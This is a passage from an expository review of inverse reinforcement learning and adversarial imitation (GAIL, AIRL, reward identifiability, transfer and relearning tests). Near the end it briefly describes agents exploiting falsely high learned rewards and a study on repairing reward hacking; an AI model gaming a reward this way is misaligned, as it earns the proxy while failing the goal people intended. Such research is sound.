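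The rank condition assumes that the learner knows both policies exactly, and Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show why this is a problem when the learner has only recordings. Their example has two states, one worth 1 and the other worth 0, and a discount factor of 0.9. In the first environment, the expert's actions have no effect. In the second, one action in one state slightly changes the probability of the next state. The matrix passes the rank test however slight that effect is. But the expert's choices barely matter in either environment, so the opposite reward, which is −1 in the good state, explains the first expert perfectly and the second almost perfectly. With a finite number of recordings, sampling noise can hide the difference. In a third environment where actions do matter, an agent trained on the opposite reward tends to leave the good state whenever it can.

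A rank test gives only a yes or no, so Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replace it with an angle. The shaping terms that are possible in an environment form a flat surface in the space of all rewards, and two environments give two such surfaces. These always share the direction that corresponds to adding a constant. The next angle between them, θ, measures how differently the two environments constrain the reward. If each expert is within ε of optimal under the inferred reward, the loss in any new environment is at most

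ε / (C sin²(θ/2))

where C depends on the task and on how random the experts are. The rank condition only requires θ to be above zero. When θ is small, halving it makes the bound about four times as large. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour acknowledge that C can be so small that the bound requires an extremely good fit.

A test of the idea used a simulated grid with wind, where one expert acted in a north wind and another in an east wind. Each expert provided between 1,000 and 1 million demonstrations. Stronger wind made the two environments differ more, and the inferred reward then transferred better, both to a south wind and to a windless grid with the controls switched around.

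### Choosing the environments

If some environments reveal more about the reward than others, a learner can need fewer demonstrations by choosing where the expert performs. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, suggest that this suits a robotics lab, where changing an object's weight or position is easy but an operator's time is limited. Their method first cycles through all the environments to get a rough estimate of the reward. It then repeatedly picks the environment that would add the most information about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain.

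After the first phase, the loss in the worst of the available environments shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations, however many environments are available. In any other environment, an extra error may remain if the loss there depends on parts of the reward that none of the available environments could reveal. The proof assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the expert is noisily rational with a known β.

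In one test, the learner could choose among 100 random mazes with three possible goals. A version that skipped the first phase did as well with 20 demonstrations as a learner that took the mazes in turn did with 100. The full method, which is the only one the guarantee covers, needed about 60 to catch up with this version. The learner often chose mazes in which the expert could not reach any goal. These were useful because a noisily rational expert wanders at random when all the squares it can reach have the same reward, so the learner can infer from the wandering that those rewards are equal.

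Villin and colleagues also learned rewards from 100 demonstrations in small random environments, then tested them on 1,000 new ones. When the training environments varied unevenly, the worst loss was 0.13 with active selection from the start and 0.20 when the learner took the environments in turn. With demonstrations from just one environment, it was 0.24 for IRL and 0.20 for plain cloning, so the inferred reward transferred worse than the copied policy, as the ambiguity would suggest. When the training environments all differed to a similar degree, active selection was only slightly better than taking turns.

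### Planning for the worst reward

More demonstrations are not always available. Lazzati and Metelli point out that most methods then pick an arbitrary reward from the feasible set and treat it as the true one. They propose choosing the option whose loss is smallest under the worst reward in the set:

choose x to minimise the maximum of L(r, x) over all rewards r in the feasible set

L(r, x) is the loss from choosing x if r is the true reward. When x is a policy for a new environment, the loss is the gap between the total reward x earns there and the highest possible total.

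Suppose the robot at the blocked route has only two candidate rewards, the true reward and the advantage reward, and must either go right or keep pushing. Going right loses nothing under the true reward and 0.09 under the advantage reward. Pushing loses 0.81 under the true reward and nothing under the advantage reward. Under the worst-case rule, the robot therefore goes right, and it doesn't need to know which reward is correct.

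The real feasible set is much larger and may include rewards under which going right is a very bad choice. Lazzati and Metelli call the smallest achievable worst-case loss the uninformativeness of the evidence for the intended use. If it is too high, the learner needs more evidence or a weaker guarantee. This approach gives an estimate of the possible loss before deployment, which picking a reward arbitrarily does not. Its drawback is that it can be too cautious, since a far-fetched reward counts as much as a plausible one. A Bayesian learner could give the far-fetched reward less weight, but it would need a reliable prior.

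Many imitation methods already work this way in effect. For example, Abbeel and Ng's guarantee holds for every set of weights up to a given size, including the worst. When the learner has to output a reward instead of a policy, the safest choice is a kind of centre of the feasible set. This centre may lie outside the set, in which case it does not explain the demonstrations, but it still limits how far the learner can be from the true reward.

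Lazzati and Metelli's algorithm, Rob-ReL, applies the rule to the narrower problem of estimating how strongly a person would prefer one policy to another. They proved limits on how much data and computation the algorithm needs and ran a small illustrative experiment. Whether the rule is practical for planning depends on how hard it is to find the worst reward in the set, which varies with the evidence and the task.

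## The discriminator as a source of reward

To plan for the worst-case reward, a learner needs a way to find it, and a classifier can do this approximately. In generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), Ho and Ermon train a discriminator to detect the remaining differences between the learner's behaviour and the expert's, and use its output as the reward. The learner trains until the discriminator can no longer distinguish the two.

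### The training loop

GAIL starts with demonstrations that include the actions, plus a policy network and a discriminator network with random weights. It then repeats four steps:

1. Run the policy in the environment and record the state-action pairs it visits.
2. Train the discriminator on these pairs and on pairs from the demonstrations. Its output D(s, a) is the estimated probability that a pair came from the expert.
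3. Turn D into a reward for each pair the policy visited. GAIL uses −log(1 − D), which is high where the pair looks like the expert's.
4. Improve the policy by reinforcement learning on this reward, then go back to step 1.

Suppose a robot arm is learning to place a fork from an expert's demonstrations. At first the arm never touches the fork, so a fork in the gripper is a sure sign of the expert and earns a high reward. Once the arm picks up the fork as often as the expert does, holding it no longer distinguishes the arm from the expert. The discriminator then has to rely on another difference, such as where the fork ends up.

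In each round, Ho and Ermon update the discriminator by one gradient step and the policy by one step of trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), a reinforcement learning method that limits how much the policy can change at once. GAIL therefore never solves a full reinforcement learning problem before revising the reward.

In Ho and Ermon's formulas, D is the probability that a pair came from the learner. According to *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025), most modern implementations instead define D as the probability that the pair came from the expert. This section uses that definition too.

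### Matching what the expert visits

The theory behind GAIL rests on the occupancy measure, which records how often a policy visits each state-action pair, with later visits discounted:

ρ_π(s, a) = π(a | s) × Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s | π)

In the earlier example with two routes and a discount factor of 0.9, the expert's occupancy is 1 for going left at the start and 0.9 for the next move, which reaches the goal. Multiplying each occupancy by its reward and adding the results gives 1 × 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, the value of the left route. The same calculation gives the value of any policy under any reward, so two policies with equal occupancies have the same value under every reward, including the one the person had in mind.

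A near match is almost as good as an exact one. Scaling by 1 − γ makes each policy's occupancies add up to 1, and ε is the sum of the absolute differences between the learner's scaled occupancies and the expert's. *Matching Multiple Experts* (Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr, 2026) notes that if rewards lie between −1 and 1, the learner's value falls short of the expert's by at most ε/(1 − γ). With a discount factor of 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the shortfall is at most 1, where values can range from −100 to 100. This bound holds for every reward in the range, whereas Abbeel and Ng's guarantee covered only rewards built from their chosen features.

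The guarantee can fail when there are other players. Matching the expert's occupancy determines the learner's policy only in states the expert visits. Bergerault and colleagues show that an opponent can exploit this by steering the game into other states, so a learner that matches the expert perfectly can still be very easy to beat.

Ho and Ermon arrived at occupancy matching by working out which policy results from running IRL and then reinforcement learning on the inferred reward. Maximum causal entropy IRL solves

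max over r, min over π of: Σ r(s, a) [ρ_E(s, a) − ρ_π(s, a)] − H(π)

where ρ_E is the expert's occupancy and H(π) measures how random the policy is. The reward r makes the expert's lead over the learner as large as possible, and the policy π makes it as small as possible. Ho and Ermon proved that the order of the two choices doesn't affect the resulting policy, so we can imagine fixing the policy first. If it visits some pair less often than the expert does, raising the reward there increases the sum without limit. If it visits a pair too often, lowering the reward there does the same. Only a policy with exactly the expert's occupancy keeps the sum finite, so IRL followed by reinforcement learning must return that policy. The reward serves only to enforce the match, and an algorithm that can match occupancies some other way doesn't need to solve for it first.

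An exact match would be a bad target when demonstrations are few. In a large environment, most state-action pairs never appear in the recordings, and the learner would have to avoid all of them. Ho and Ermon therefore add a penalty on the reward, which replaces the exact match with a distance to minimise. The choice of penalty determines the distance:

- Restricting the reward to a weighted sum of features, with weights of limited size, gives Abbeel and Ng's method. It works in large environments, but it may fail to imitate the expert if the features leave out something that matters.
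- GAIL's penalty allows any reward function that is positive everywhere, and grows when the expert's own pairs earn little. The distance is then the best score a discriminator can achieve at telling the two occupancies apart. Apart from a constant, this is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero only when the occupancies are equal.

### What the discriminator estimates

Take one state-action pair, and let p be its density under the expert and q its density under the current policy. If the discriminator trains on equal numbers of examples from each, its expected score on this pair is proportional to

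p log D + q log(1 − D)

Setting the derivative p/D − q/(1 − D) to zero gives the best possible output:

D = p / (p + q)

It follows that D/(1 − D) = p/q, so a well-trained discriminator estimates a density ratio, which is how many times as often the expert visits the pair as the current policy does. If p is 0.3 and q is 0.1, D is 0.75 and the ratio is 3.

*On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Chirra, Teoh and colleagues, 2025) treats estimating this ratio and turning it into a reward as separate stages. It lists four common ways to turn the ratio into a reward, each of which corresponds to minimising a different distance between the occupancies. Below, ℓ is the logarithm of the ratio, log D − log(1 − D).

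| Reward | Expert 0.3, policy 0.1 | Both 0.3 | Expert 0.1, policy 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ (used by AIRL, a later method) | 1.10 | 0 | −1.10 |
| −log(1 − D) (GAIL) | 1.39 | 0.69 | 0.29 |
| log D | −0.29 | −0.69 | −1.39 |
| −ℓ × exp(ℓ) (FAIRL) | −3.30 | 0 | 0.37 |

The first three rewards all favour state-action pairs that the policy visits less often than the expert does. GAIL's reward is always positive and log D is always negative, so each biases the learner when its behaviour affects how long a run lasts. FAIRL instead gives a small reward for visiting a pair more often than the expert does and a steep penalty for visiting it less often.

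Chirra and colleagues looked for alternatives to these formulas by having a language model write new reward functions as code and combine the better ones. They scored each function by training a policy with it and measuring how far the policy's behaviour was from the expert's. The search used one simple video game, and the best function then beat all four rewards in the table on average across other games and simulated robots. It has no convergence guarantee, because they chose it only for how well it trains a policy and did not require it to correspond to a known distance.

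### Why the signal fades

The reward for a state-action pair depends on the current policy, so it can change even when the person's goal does not. If the expert's density at a pair is 0.3 and the policy's density rises from 0.1 to 0.3, the AIRL reward falls from 1.10 to 0. If the policy's density overshoots to 0.6, the reward drops to −0.69.

When the policy matches the expert everywhere, D is 0.5 for every pair they visit. The AIRL reward is then 0, GAIL's is 0.69 and log D is −0.69. When all runs have the same length, a constant reward can't favour one behaviour over another, so this final discriminator would give no guidance for training a new robot. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider GAIL's discriminator unsuitable as a reward for this reason. It is a training signal for improving one particular policy, not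 a description of the goal.

In practice, an output close to 0.5 doesn't prove that the policy has succeeded. Sohm, Ramachandran and D'Andrea (2026), in *KlaskTron-IL*, trained GAIL on a simulated version of Klask, a table game in which each player steers a peg to knock a ball into the other's goal. The discriminator classified only 55 to 60 per cent of examples correctly, yet the policy played badly and mostly drifted towards the centre. To see what the discriminator had learned, they varied only the distance between peg and ball in expert examples. Its output fell steadily as the distance grew, so it had learned that good players stay near the ball. But the output fell only from 0.52 to 0.50, which left the policy with very little to learn from.

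Sohm and colleagues do not conclude that this narrow range caused the failure. The GAIL policy could move its peg five times as fast as the expert and was at full speed on 99.65 per cent of steps, so the discriminator may have told the two apart by speed alone. They also froze the discriminator whenever it became too accurate on the policy's examples, a common way to keep training stable.

An overly accurate discriminator also causes problems. If it assigns everything the policy does a near-zero probability of being real, GAIL's reward is close to 0 everywhere and log D heads towards minus infinity. *Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)* (2025) describes an experiment that paused the policy and kept training only the discriminator. The reward was unstable even though the policy's behaviour was no longer changing.

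### A discriminator that contains the reward

GAIL borrows its structure from generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which a generator produces, say, images while a discriminator learns to tell them from real ones. Finn, Christiano and colleagues (2016), in *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models*, showed that a discriminator can contain a lasting reward if it has the right form. They build it from the path model of maximum entropy IRL:

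D(τ) = [exp(R(τ)) / Z] / [exp(R(τ)) / Z + q(τ)]

Here τ is a whole run, R(τ) is its learned total reward, Z is the partition function and q(τ) is the probability density of the run under the current policy. An ordinary GAN has no access to q, but the probabilities of a policy's own actions can be computed. Since the formula already includes q, the network only has to learn R and Z.

The best discriminator is still p/(p + q), so exp(R)/Z must equal the expert's density p. If p is 0.3 for some run, R − log Z is log 0.3, or −1.20, whatever the policy does. As the policy's density q rises from 0.1 to 0.3, D still falls from 0.75 to 0.5, but this change comes entirely from q, which is known. R doesn't depend on q, so it still ranks the runs at the end of training.

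Finn and colleagues proved that training this kind of GAN amounts to maximum entropy IRL. Their proof has three parts:

- The value of Z that minimises the discriminator's loss is a sampling estimate of the partition function. It uses a mixture of the expert's runs and the policy's, which avoids the sum over all possible paths.
- With that Z, the gradient of the discriminator's loss with respect to the reward's parameters equals the gradient in maximum entropy IRL.
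- If the policy maximises log D − log(1 − D), this works out as R(τ) − log Z − log q(τ). On average, the policy is therefore maximising reward plus entropy, as the maximum entropy model requires.

The disagreement here is smaller than it seems. Finn and colleagues accept that nobody can recover the reward from GAIL's discriminator, because the discriminator has no fixed form and does not use the policy's density. They see GAIL as doing IRL implicitly and then discarding the discriminator. They claim that a different discriminator would have made the reward recoverable.

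Their paper has no experiments. When Fu and colleagues implemented the method as written, they found that scoring whole runs made the estimates so noisy that the policy learned very poorly. Scoring single steps, with π(a | s) in place of q(τ), is the obvious fix, but at the optimum this version learns the expert's advantage, the reward that sent the robot into the wall in the blocked-route example. Keeping the reward separate from the policy is therefore not enough to recover what the person wanted, because the ambiguity from shaping remains.

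### How well GAIL imitates

Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks. The experts were policies trained by reinforcement learning on each task's true reward, which the imitators never saw. Each demonstration was a sample of about 50 state-action pairs. The results below are for the fewest demonstrations they tried on each task, and higher scores are better.

| Task | Demonstrations | Random policy | Cloning | GAIL | Expert |
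|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole (balancing a pole) | 1 | 19 | 72 | 200 | 200 |
| HalfCheetah (running) | 4 | −282 | −494 | 4,516 | 4,463 |
| Hopper (one-legged hopping) | 4 | 14 | 51 | 3,614 | 3,571 |
| Ant (four-legged walking) | 4 | −70 | 1,612 | 3,187 | 4,228 |
| Humanoid (two-legged walking) | 80 | 123 | 1,397 | 10,201 | 9,575 |
| Reacher (pointing an arm) | 4 | −43 | −11 | −67 | −4 |

GAIL reached at least 70 per cent of the expert's performance in nearly every locomotion test. Cloning improved with more data but never caught up with GAIL on the humanoid, where cloning scored 5,661 with 240 demonstrations. The exception was Reacher, where GAIL did worse than acting at random when given four demonstrations and still trailed cloning when given 18.

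Some of GAIL's advantage over cloning comes from practice in the environment, but two older methods also had that practice. Both match weighted features, and one scored 3,572 on Hopper with four demonstrations, almost the same as GAIL. But on Ant, both did far worse than random. This fits Ho and Ermon's argument that a fixed set of features may be unable to express what makes the expert's behaviour good.

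GAIL used 25 million state-action pairs from practice on most of the locomotion tasks and 75 million on the humanoid, roughly as many as reinforcement learning had needed to train the experts from the true reward. Collecting that much practice is feasible in a simulator but rarely on a real robot. The locomotion scores appear to come from a single trained policy per setting, so they don't show how much the results vary between training runs.

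### Which design choices matter

Later papers changed many parts of GAIL at once, which made it hard to tell which changes helped. In *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) implemented more than 50 design choices in one program and trained over 500,000 agents with random combinations of them. The ten tasks covered simulated walking and a five-fingered hand that turned a pen, opened a door or hammered a nail. Each task came with 11 demonstrations, and the door and hammer tasks had both human and machine-generated sets.

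Implementation details often mattered more than the choice of algorithm. Rescaling the observations could change performance more than switching the reward function or the reinforcement learning method, and it helped on some tasks but hurt on others. The best discriminators were small, with a single hidden layer. Measures to stop the discriminator from overfitting helped on the harder tasks but made little difference on the four easiest. Spectral normalisation, which limits how sharply the output can change with the input, was the best of these measures overall, though dropout and weight decay, both standard in supervised learning, did nearly as well.

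Orsini and colleagues also tested the single-step version of Finn and colleagues' idea, in which the discriminator uses the policy's action probabilities. This change made imitation significantly worse, mainly because it worked badly with one popular algorithm that learns from old data. They point out that the change was meant to recover a transferable reward, which their scores did not measure.

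The AIRL reward did best with machine-generated demonstrations, as long as the program corrected for differences in run length, while GAIL's original reward did better with human demonstrations. Smaller discriminators with stronger protection against overfitting also worked better with human demonstrations, and hiding the person's actions from the discriminator improved the results.

Orsini and colleagues suggest that this is because people are harder to match. People may pause to think, and in these recordings they decided when the task was over, whereas every run by the learner lasted exactly 200 steps. An exact match may therefore be impossible, and the AIRL reward is based on a distance that can become infinite if the policy visits even one state the expert never visits. GAIL's distance has an upper limit. This explanation is plausible but rests on only two tasks with human data. Still,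 the results are a reason to be wary of the many studies, including Ho and Ermon's, in which every expert is a trained policy.

### Starting with a better reward

Ho and Ermon suggested initializing GAIL's policy with behavioral cloning, which needs no interaction with the environment. Orsini and colleagues found that this barely helps. The cloned policy starts well but soon gets worse, because its first updates use rewards from a discriminator that still has random weights.

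Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Policy-Reward Co-Pretraining for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, give a theoretical account of this. Their bound on the gap between expert and learner has a term for the starting policy and another for the starting reward. The reward term is

(expert's lead under the true reward − expert's lead under the starting reward) / K

where the lead is over the starting policy and K is the number of rounds of practice. If the expert is ahead by 10 under the true reward but only by 2 under a random one, this term adds 0.08 after 100 rounds. Cloning reduces the policy term but leaves the discriminator's reward as random as before. A further term depends only on the number of demonstrations, N, and shrinks like 1/√N, so practice alone can't remove it.

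Xu and colleagues improve the starting reward by setting it to log π(a | s), where π is the cloned policy. The logarithm of a maximum entropy expert's own policy is a shaped version of the true reward, and shaping does not change how much the expert's return exceeds that of other policies. The starting reward therefore only has to be close to some shaped version of the true reward. With this starting reward, the reward term in the bound shrinks in proportion to 1/(KN), and with enough demonstrations the total bound is better than the known bound for training from scratch.

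The bound also contains a constant C, the largest ratio, over all states, of how often the cloned policy visits a state to how often the expert does. C can be very large if the cloned policy drifts into states the expert rarely visits, so compounding errors can still make the guarantee useless. The proof also assumes an environment small enough to list every state. In experiments with neural networks on eight simulated control tasks, the method learned at least as fast as earlier ones. Pretraining only the policy was little better than no pretraining. Each result came from three training runs, and the experts were again trained policies.

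This reward speeds up training, although it adds nothing to what the cloned policy already contains. It favours the expert's actions in the first round, when a random discriminator would push the policy in arbitrary directions.

### How fast the error can shrink

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Benefits of Regularization*, studied two additions common in practical systems: a penalty on large rewards and a penalty on policies that stray far from a reference policy. They proved that with both in place, the error falls roughly in proportion to

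1/K + 1/N

where K is now the number of practice runs. Cutting the error to a tenth therefore takes about ten times as many demonstrations and practice runs. Under earlier worst-case bounds for similarly general settings, it took about a hundred times as many of each. The reward penalty keeps the discriminator from changing too much between rounds and absorbs some of the sampling noise, while the policy penalty makes planning errors matter less.

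The faster rate applies to an error that includes the two penalties, and Zhou and colleagues stress that it doesn't carry over directly to the ordinary gap between expert and learner. For that gap, learning from some experts who act partly at random provably requires a number of demonstrations that grows with the inverse square of the error. Weakening the penalties brings the two kinds of error closer together but also makes the new bound larger.

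## Whether a learned reward works outside its training run

Bounds like these compare the learner with the expert in the environment where the learner trained. If the robot has to work in a different environment, or an engineer wants to train a second robot, the reward must still work after the discriminator's training run ends. Fu and colleagues designed adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) to extract such a reward from the discriminator.

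### Separating the goal from the route

AIRL starts from the single-step discriminator:

D(s, a) = exp(f(s, a)) / [exp(f(s, a)) + π(a | s)]

Here π is the learner's current policy and f is a neural network. Once the learner matches the expert, D is 0.5 everywhere, so exp(f) equals the expert's action probability and f is the logarithm of that probability. If the expert goes left 80 per cent of the time and right 20 per cent, f is −0.22 for left and −1.61 for right. For a maximum entropy expert, this logarithm is the action's advantage, which failed as a reward in the blocked-route example.

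Fu and colleagues therefore restrict the form of f:

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

The function g depends only on the current state, and h plays the part of a shaping potential. If every action has one certain outcome, the expert's advantage is

r(s) + γV(s′) − V(s)

where r is the true reward and V(s) is the total the expert can expect from state s onwards. The two expressions have the same form, so g can settle on the reward while h settles on V, which depends on the layout of the environment. After training, an engineer can discard h and train a new policy on g in a different environment.

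Fu and colleagues call a reward disentangled if it leads to the same best policy as the true reward under every set of dynamics being considered. They proved that g equals r plus a constant, and h equals V plus a constant, under these conditions:

- The true reward depends only on the current state.
- The dynamics are decomposable. Two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step, and links chain together, so that if A is linked to B and B to C, then A is linked to C. Every state must be linked to every other.
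- Each action has one certain outcome.
- Training reaches the optimum, where f is exactly the expert's advantage.

To see why, set the two expressions equal and rearrange them:

g(s) − r(s) + V(s) − h(s) = γ[V(s′) − h(s′)]

The left side does not depend on the next state, so V − h must be the same for every state the agent could move to from s. The links between states make V − h constant across the whole environment, so g − r is constant too.

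The constant is harmless unless the agent's behaviour affects how long a run lasts.

### How restrictive the conditions are

Fu and colleagues give another example of an action-dependent reward that fails when the dynamics change. It has three states, which could be a hall and two rooms. In the hall, button a leads to room A and button b leads to room B. Returning to the hall gives a reward of 1 from room A and −1 from room B. A reward of 1 for pressing a and −1 for pressing b explains the same behaviour. If the buttons swap destinations, an agent trained on the second reward keeps pressing a and gets −1 under the first reward on every trip.

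Some goals depend on actions, such as moving a fork with little effort. A state-only reward can't express these unless the state records the effort. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running task, AIRL scored 1,840 when its reward could depend on actions and 892 when it could not. The expert scored 1,811. The usual reward for this task penalizes large actions, which may explain part of the gap. The difference was smaller on the four-legged ant, where AIRL scored 1,239 with actions and 1,089 without.

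The linking condition fails in the blocked-route example. After the first junction, each state has only one successor, so nothing links the later states to the rest. If the robot could also wait in place, each state would lead both to itself and to the next one, and the condition would hold. Fu and colleagues report that all their test environments satisfy the condition.

When outcomes are partly random, f is only a noisy estimate of the advantage and the proof of exact recovery no longer applies, but AIRL can still work. In a test with 16 states, four actions and randomly drawn transition matrices, the state-only version recovered the true reward up to a constant. The action-dependent version recovered a shaped advantage, and when the transition matrix changed, a policy trained on that advantage did only slightly better than acting at random.

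### The moved wall and the disabled ant

Fu and colleagues then tested transfer in two larger simulations. In the first, a point had to reach a goal in a small maze by going around the left side of a wall during training and the right side in the test. Only AIRL with a state-only reward produced a policy that reached the goal consistently. The action-dependent rewards encouraged the agent to follow the old, now-blocked path.

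In the second test, AIRL inferred a reward from an ant running forwards on four legs. Fu and colleagues then shrank and disabled its two front legs and trained a new policy on the inferred reward. The ant learned to face the direction of travel and crawl on its hind legs, whereas the original expert ran sideways.

| Method | Score of the disabled ant (mean of 5 runs) |
|---|---|
| New policy trained on the true reward | 315.5 |
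| New policy trained on AIRL's state-only reward | 130.3 |
| New policy trained on a state-only reward from Finn and colleagues' whole-run method | −43.4 |
| GAIL policy from the healthy ant, without retraining | −58.8 |

The review *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this a dramatic demonstration that AIRL's reward is portable. The new gait is impressive, but the AIRL ant reached only 41 per cent of the score possible with the true reward. The comparison with GAIL is also uneven, because the AIRL ant practised with its disabled legs and the GAIL ant did not. The result shows that a fixed policy transfers badly, but it does not show that GAIL's discriminator would make a worse reward. The action-dependent version of AIRL is a fairer comparison, because it also trained a new policy in the changed environment.

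The form of g may also have helped. In these two simulations, h was a two-layer neural network, but g was a linear function, which has little room to store details of the route.

### Which environments allow recovery

Later researchers often found that AIRL transferred poorly, and some blamed the linking condition. *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) shows that the condition can hold without guaranteeing that the reward can be recovered. In its three-state counterexample, the agent moves from the middle state to each of the three with probability one third, and it cannot leave the other two. All three states are linked, but because the move is random, the expert's behaviour constrains only an average over them.

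They propose a different condition:

rank(P − I) = |S| − 1

P is the matrix of transition probabilities between states when the expert acts, I is the identity matrix, and |S| is the number of states. In the counterexample the rank is 1, but the condition requires 2.

This condition isn't decisive either, because P averages over the expert's actions and so doesn't show what the expert could choose. A conveyor belt that carries an agent around a loop of states passes the rank test, but the agent never makes a choice, so its behaviour reveals nothing about its reward. Conversely, the three outcomes in the counterexample could come from three separate actions, each with a guaranteed result. P could then be exactly the same and still fail the test, but the expert's choices would reveal how it values each outcome, and the proof by Fu and colleagues would hold. Rolland and colleagues' condition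 for two environments avoids this problem by keeping a separate table for each action.

Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024), in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask how often the rank condition holds when the transition probabilities are unknown. They treat each row of P as a random draw, with every probability distribution over next states equally likely. As the number of states grows, P − I almost always has exactly one singular value of zero, and the others approach 1, so the condition holds by a wide margin. Simulations with 900 and 2,500 states gave the same result.

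However, every state in such a random world can lead directly to every other, while a robot in a maze can move directly only to neighbouring positions. The proof allows for a limited number of obstacles, and in the simulations the singular values moved further from 1 as the barriers grew wider. Passing the rank test does not guarantee recovery, so this analysis can't rule out the environment as the cause of AIRL's failures.

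### The training algorithm matters too

Both 2024 papers attribute much of the problem to the reinforcement learning algorithm that trains the policy alongside the discriminator. They compare proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which learns from the current policy's latest runs, with soft actor-critic (SAC), which also reuses old runs and adds a bonus for random behaviour. With SAC, AIRL became much better at imitation on four simulated tasks, but the rewards it learned transferred badly.

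Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the randomness bonus. They prove that the recovered reward then contains the extra term

γα E[log π*(a′ | s′)]

where α is the weight of the bonus and π* is the expert's policy. The policy depends on the old environment, so the reward does too. The proof assumes that the learner values randomness and the expert does not. With the maximum entropy expert that Fu and colleagues assume, and the same α for both, the extra term would disappear.

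The random-matrix paper gives another explanation. An algorithm that learns from old actions may weight each one by the ratio of its probability under the current policy to its probability under the policy that took it. These weights vary, which makes the updates noisier and the reward harder to recover. But SAC, as usually implemented, doesn't use such weights.

Both papers address the problem by using PPO while learning the reward and SAC to train the new policy. Their tests covered three maze changes and two altered ants, one with disabled legs and one with legs twice as long, with five random seeds each. In all five tests, this combination performed nearly as well as SAC trained on the true reward. Using SAC in the first stage gave poor results whichever algorithm trained the new policy. Rewards saved at several points late in training also transferred well, so the success did not depend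 on picking one particular checkpoint.

This practical result is better supported than either explanation. An algorithm that reuses old runs but has no randomness bonus could help distinguish between the explanations. Zhang and colleagues tried one, but its gradients vanished during imitation.

### Training a new policy from scratch

A learned reward can fail even when the environment stays the same. Fu and colleagues note that rewards saved at the end of training are often hard for a new policy to learn from. The discriminator only has to separate the expert from the current policy, so it can lose the signal it gave to earlier policies. To reduce this problem, they also trained the discriminator on samples from the previous 20 rounds.

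A relearning test checks for this failure. The experimenter freezes the learned reward, trains a new policy on it from random initial weights, and scores that policy on the true task. The original policy's score can't replace this test because that policy learned from a series of changing rewards, while the new one learns only from the final reward.

In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) studied relearning with rewards inferred from preferences instead of demonstrations. A program compared pairs of short clips and usually preferred the one with the higher true reward. A network learned a reward from these comparisons while a policy trained on that reward and supplied new clips.

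McKinney and colleagues varied how long this first policy trained on HalfCheetah, from 1 million to 8 million steps, while keeping the number of comparisons fixed. For each training length, they learned ten rewards and trained five new policies on each. Longer training improved the first policy but made the new policies worse. The researchers suggest that a well-trained policy supplies mostly good clips, so the reward network learns little about the poor behaviour that a new policy starts with.

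They found another cause in a grid with two rooms, where the agent earned reward for staying in the inner room. The first policy rarely visited the outer room, and the network sometimes assigned falsely high rewards to places there. Some new policies went to those places and earned almost none of the true reward. Averaging five networks reduced these false high rewards, and every new policy then did at least as well as the original. In a simpler grid, training the first policy for longer did not hurt relearning, unlike in HalfCheetah.

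AIRL also learns from a policy that improves during training, so it could have the same lack of varied data. McKinney and colleagues did not test AIRL.

The length of the second training run can also matter. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses feedback to correct flawed rewards. New policies trained on the corrected rewards were close to optimal in simulations of traffic control, glucose monitoring and a pandemic. But in glucose monitoring, performance got worse when the new policy trained for many more steps than the researchers had used while correcting the reward. They recommend keeping the two training lengths the same, which makes the reward less useful to someone with a stronger algorithm or more computing power.

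### A relearning test on real ships

Most of these experiments use artificial experts, but Vaidheeswaran, Jayakody and colleagues (2026), in *Does Latent Context Help?*, ran a relearning test on human behaviour, using 3,186 voyages by 202 cargo ships and tankers in the Canadian Arctic. They divided the sea into 14,206 hexagonal cells, each about 7 kilometres wide. At each step a ship could stay where it was or move to a neighbouring cell. Each move always led to the chosen cell, which suits AIRL's theorem.

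Rewards were learned from some ships, then frozen and used to train new policies with PPO. The table gives the share of runs that reached the destination on voyages by ships not in the training data, averaged over three seeds.

| Frozen reward | Runs that reached the destination |
|---|---|
| None (random moves) | 8.9% |
| Weighted sum of features, from maximum causal entropy IRL | 38.5% at its peak, later 17.5% |
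| Discriminator's log-odds, without AIRL's split | 59.1% |
| GAIL's discriminator reward | 61.7% |
| State-only g from AIRL | 80.9% |

The split into g and h clearly helped. GAIL's result is more surprising, since in theory its final discriminator should provide no useful training signal. In practice, training probably stopped before the policy fully matched the expert. GAIL's results also varied more between seeds than AIRL's.

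A learned reward can also be useful for training a new policy even when the policy trained alongside it performs poorly. One method in the study inferred hidden traits for each ship, and its original policy reached only 4.2 per cent of destinations. A new policy trained on the same frozen reward reached 59.2 per cent.

Reaching the destination is only part of what a captain wants, and the true reward for these voyages is unknown. The weighted sum of features produced the most realistic routes, at most about 46 kilometres from the real ones on average, but the examples shown followed the right corridor without ending at the destination. The policies trained on two of the nonlinear rewards reached the destination by less direct routes. The best model for predicting a ship's next move was a sequence network that learned no reward. Vaidheeswaran and colleagues conclude that no single measure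 is enough to judge a learned reward. Their test used the same map throughout, so it shows that a new policy can learn from the reward but does not show that the reward would still work if the dynamics changed.

Relearning can also work for language models. *IR³* (2026) infers a reward from a trained model's answers and then trains another policy on it. That policy won 48.1 per cent of comparisons with the original, where 50 per cent would mean the two were equally good. Supervised imitation won 38.5 per cent, and direct preference optimisation, which skips the separate reward, won 49.6 per cent. The explicit reward was therefore not needed to reproduce the behaviour, but researchers can inspect it.

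### Looking inside a learned reward

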